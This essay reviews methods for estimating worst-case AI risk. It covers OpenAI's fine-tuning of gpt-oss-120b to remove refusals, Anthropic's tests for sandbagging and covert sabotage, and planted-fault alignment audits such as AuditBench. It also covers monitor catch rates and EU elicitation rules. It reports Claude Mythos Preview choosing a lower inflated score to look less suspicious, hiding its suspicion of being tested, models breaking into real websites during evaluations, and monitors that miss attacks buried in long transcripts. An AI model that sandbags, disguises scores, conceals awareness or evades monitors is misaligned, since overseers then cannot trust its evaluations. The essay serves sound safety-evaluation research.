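Anyone can download and retrain the open-weight gpt-oss models, so attackers can train away their refusals. Testing only the released version would therefore reveal little about misuse. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They simulated an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

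They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and specialist data, including exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was weakest compared with human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises at high-school, college and unclassified levels, and saved the professional-level exercises for the final test.

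The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for gpt-oss after training |
|---|---|
| **Written answers about biological threats** | Rose from 0%, because of refusals, to above the expert baseline of 20%, but below o3 |
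| **Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how** | One point above o3 |
| **Finding errors in published protocols** | Below o3 and below the expert baseline of 54% |
| **Troubleshooting unpublished protocols** | Below o3, above other open-weight models |
| **Four outside biology tests, from SecureBio** | About level with o3 on average |
| **Professional hacking exercises** | Slightly higher, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
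| **Five simulated networks** | 0% without hints, the same as every other model |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. That conclusion relies on the comparison with o3, so any weakness in the tests that put o3 below High would weaken it too.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models in general more dangerous. The trained version of gpt-oss was usually the most capable model tested in biology, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

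### When training leaves the score flat

The biology training clearly had an effect, because a model that had refused almost every question in one test beat the expert baseline afterward. This gives some weight to the model's poor performance on protocols, since the training included data aimed at that skill and the model still scored below the experts.

The biology result is a poor control for the cybersecurity training, however, because it shows that the training could remove refusals but not that it could draw out hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and using the browser, and neither could help much with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking exercises. The trained model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

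The flat score on professional exercises could therefore mean that the training worked but the model had little ability left to elicit. It could also mean that the training failed, for example because 264 exercises were too few, and that a better attempt would have raised the score.

The model's scores on the exercises it trained on would help tell these apart. If they rose a lot while the professional score stayed flat, the training worked but the improvement did not carry over to harder problems. If they stayed flat too, the training itself is suspect. Wallace and colleagues leave the trained model's high-school and college scores out of their main comparison because it had already seen those exercises. This keeps the ranking fair but omits the most natural check on the training. The college scores would be more useful for that check, since the model was already good at the high-school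 exercises and had less room to improve.

Other evidence suggests that the flat score was not just the result of one bad training run. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it choose among several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. Training on correct solutions was an important addition because, in experiments by Ryd and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone recovered almost none of the same model's hidden mathematical ability.

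All these attempts could still have been weakened by the agent software, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge was simple. They also acknowledge that more elaborate software has helped in other studies. They report that the model often ran out of time, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. They see these as failures of general ability, which would explain why training on hacking did little. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, though, giving up too soon might count as a bad habit that evaluators should try to fix.

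Wallace and colleagues extrapolate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. They note that that many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The simulated networks are less informative. No model solved any of the five without hints, so there was no model known to have the skill with which to check that the procedure could detect it. Even if the five were a random sample of such networks, a model that failed all of them could still be able to solve up to 45% of such networks, at 95% confidence.

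OpenAI could have tested the cybersecurity training directly by hiding a known hacking skill in a copy of gpt-oss, running the same training and measuring the recovery rate. A high rate would have made the flat score much more convincing.

### Anthropic on sandbagging

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview might secretly undermine the company's work. Anthropic argued, in part, that the model is bad at acting covertly. One test, SHADE-Arena, requires a model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

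A low score is reassuring here, so a deceptive model would have a reason to fail on purpose. Anthropic tried to raise the score with better prompts but had little success. It also tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which scored slightly lower than the ordinary model. This makes refusals an unlikely explanation for the low score, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of sandbagging. In the UK AISI game, removing refusals didn't recover the hidden abilities of either sandbagger.

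Anthropic did no fine-tuning on the side tasks themselves, and says it therefore cannot rule out sandbagging from other motives. Its explanation for the omission is reasonable, since the obvious method, rewarding the model for getting past a monitor that reads its reasoning, could teach it to evade monitors, and the results would then overstate its original ability. Anthropic suggests training a hidden goal into the model instead, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it. Evaluators could then measure how well the model hides the goal during ordinary work, where it would have less reason to suspect a test.

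For now, Anthropic relies partly on trends. Scores on the side tasks have risen by plausible amounts from one generation to the next, and Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could underperform by exactly the amount needed to match that trend. But the model did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on two other tests. In one, it had to keep a password secret through a long conversation, and in the other, it had to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate.

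If a score that fits the trend is evidence against sandbagging, a score below the trend should be at least some evidence for it. Anthropic calls the two results surprising but offers ordinary explanations. Mythos Preview was vulnerable to the same password attacks as an earlier model, and in the other test it tended to second-guess itself whenever its own method indicated that it should act. These explanations are plausible, and they support Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than the trend does.

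Anthropic also found one case of deliberate underperformance. In a test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. It was disguising an inflated score rather than hiding a dangerous ability, but it still chose a score for the impression it would make. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, though less confident than for earlier models.

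### Models that recognise tests

In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Mythos Preview suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its written reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity.

Anthropic's main answer was to monitor the model's real work inside the company, where there was no test to recognise. But ordinary work includes few of the strange or extreme situations that might provoke bad behaviour.

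Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity associated with being tested and repeated some of its tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The increased cooperation shows that the suppression had some effect. Anthropic would need to try the method on a model trained to behave well only during tests to learn whether it would expose such a model. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect this kind of misalignment.

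Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that test awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This is a good objection because most models that detect a test are not dangerously misaligned, so the average effect of test awareness may be small even if the effect on a dangerous model is large.

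### How reliable is an alignment audit?

An alignment audit searches for hidden goals or other faults in a model's behaviour. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research defines **assessment reliability** as the chance that an audit detects misalignment if it is present. It corresponds to rq, the chance that a capability test detects an ability that is present.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that audits never flag an aligned model. If an audit that detects 95% of misaligned models finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. It falls only to about 5% if the audit detects 50% of them, and to about 8% if it detects 20%.

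Developers can estimate reliability by auditing models in which they have planted a fault. Anthropic counts four such exercises and reports that its audits succeeded in all but the latest. It describes the latest one and the following earlier work:

| Model | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 3.5** | A subtle hidden objective, optimised to be hard to find | Human investigators found it |
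| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | Ten odd behaviours, set by instructions in the prompt | An automated audit found seven |
| **Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4** | Subtle misalignment from realistic training | The audit rated all four as worse than their baselines |
| **Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Training to undermine Anthropic, but not to conceal it | A person and an automated auditor found all three and cleared two benign models |
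| **Most recent exercise** | Adding bugs to code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

In the first exercise, a blind game, Anthropic gave four teams a model without telling them its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. One of the three misses on Sonnet 3.5 was passive sandbagging on research, which Anthropic says auditors could confuse with ordinary weakness.

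Three successes in four exercises are weak evidence of reliability. If the faults had been drawn at random from all possible faults, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. But the researchers chose each fault, and that choice largely determines how hard the audit will be.

Anthropic gives several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the latest miss. The planted behaviour does not occur when its staff use models as they currently do, so a real model with the same fault would do no harm until that usage changed. Its monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data that caused it. Anthropic had also never claimed that audits would catch behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

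There are also good reasons to take the miss seriously. Anthropic says that the conditions for the bad behaviour are plausible in real use, and a new tool could bring them about. The researchers had chosen a behaviour that was hard to detect but had not trained the model to conceal it, so an audit that misses this model might easily miss one that also lies about what it does. In *Claude Mythos* (thezvi), the same blogger takes the exercise as confirmation that a misaligned model could get through all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, if it arrived at one during training without anyone noticing.

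On the fairest reading, the exercise refutes any general claim that Anthropic's audits are reliable, but it does not show how well they work on faults that affect most of what a model does.

### Fifty-six planted faults

AuditBench offers a much larger set of known positives. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each fault using either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using examples of good concealment either alone or combined with penalties for confessing. All 56 resulting models showed their fault more strongly than the original Llama did. Without this check, a good audit could appear to fail because the fault had not been planted successfully.

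The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Chat, plus a second model that writes many text fragments for the target to continue** | 58.0% |
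| **Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool** | 30.9% |
| **Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty** | 22.3% |

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the fault. Across all the tools, the auditor averaged 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and from examples of concealment, but only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had been penalised for confessing. The text-fragment tool reached 86.6% on the first group. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the second group, and most did worse.

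A developer who validated that tool only on the first group would think that a clean audit cut the chance of misalignment from 10% to 1.5%. If the real model resembled the second group, and the audit had the average reliability for that group, the chance would still be 8%. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

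Some tools worked on their own but failed to help the auditor. In one case, a tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming competitions. The hidden fault was cheating on programming tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor had a simple version of the text-completion tool, it never used the tool. The positive control therefore has to cover the whole audit, including whoever interprets the evidence.

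These success rates are not estimates for Anthropic's own audits, which also use human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues say further work would probably improve the agent's performance. But allowing ten guesses makes the test generous, and faults from a short round of extra training may be easier to find than natural ones. Every model in the set has a planted fault, so the results also don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. Such false positives were the blue team's most common mistake in the AISI game.

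### Anthropic's case for trusting a clean audit

Anthropic distinguishes between coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues bad goals in most of what it does, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. It considers the coherent kind more dangerous but easier to find, because an auditor has more chances to see it. An audit of 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly catch a model that visibly misbehaves on one input in 100, but has only about a 1% chance of catching one that does so on one input in 100,000.

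A coherently misaligned model could hide its goals on most inputs. Anthropic replies that its models are not good enough at secrecy to do this consistently. This argument is partly circular, because the evidence for it includes covert-action tests that such a model would have a reason to fail. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes in the August report that many of its other claims would not hold if the models did have strong covert abilities.

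The argument is less circular because it also draws on evidence from outside those tests. Anthropic had used earlier models widely without seeing the warning signs it would expect if they had coherent bad goals. It gives this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from earlier models was unusually large.

Anthropic also tested its monitoring with known positives. It inserted five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's real traffic, and the second stage of its monitoring system caught four. This control is well matched, though small, because the attacks had to be picked out from the same traffic as a real one would. In other tests, the monitor caught 14 of 15 kinds of attack that a model had devised, but almost none that used the best strategy found by a METR researcher. In a separate benchmark, an early version of the monitor caught 90% of attacks when they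 appeared on their own and 5% when they sat in the middle of a very long harmless transcript. A newer version caught 87% and 32%, respectively. Anthropic points out that the long-transcript test is less realistic, because its real system checks a transcript many times as it grows.

Even a good monitor will miss incidents in evaluations it doesn't cover. Anthropic's models broke into real websites in three incidents during evaluations, and according to thezvi, the company noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic had said in April that its main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations.

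Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI also sets requirements for elicitation, in the appendix on evaluations (Appendix 3) to its chapter on the most capable models. Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Their methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model.

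The Future of Life Institute's example measures include fine-tuning, better tools and prompts, and more compute during the test. These are all ways to elicit more capability from a model, not positive controls.

The code's general principles arguably support using a control anyway. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If testing elicitation on models with hidden abilities becomes standard practice, a company that skips it will find it harder to claim that its methods are state of the art. That argument would be hard to make today because few developers publish a recovery rate.

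Signing is also optional. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, and that the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't sign could include a positive control in its evidence.
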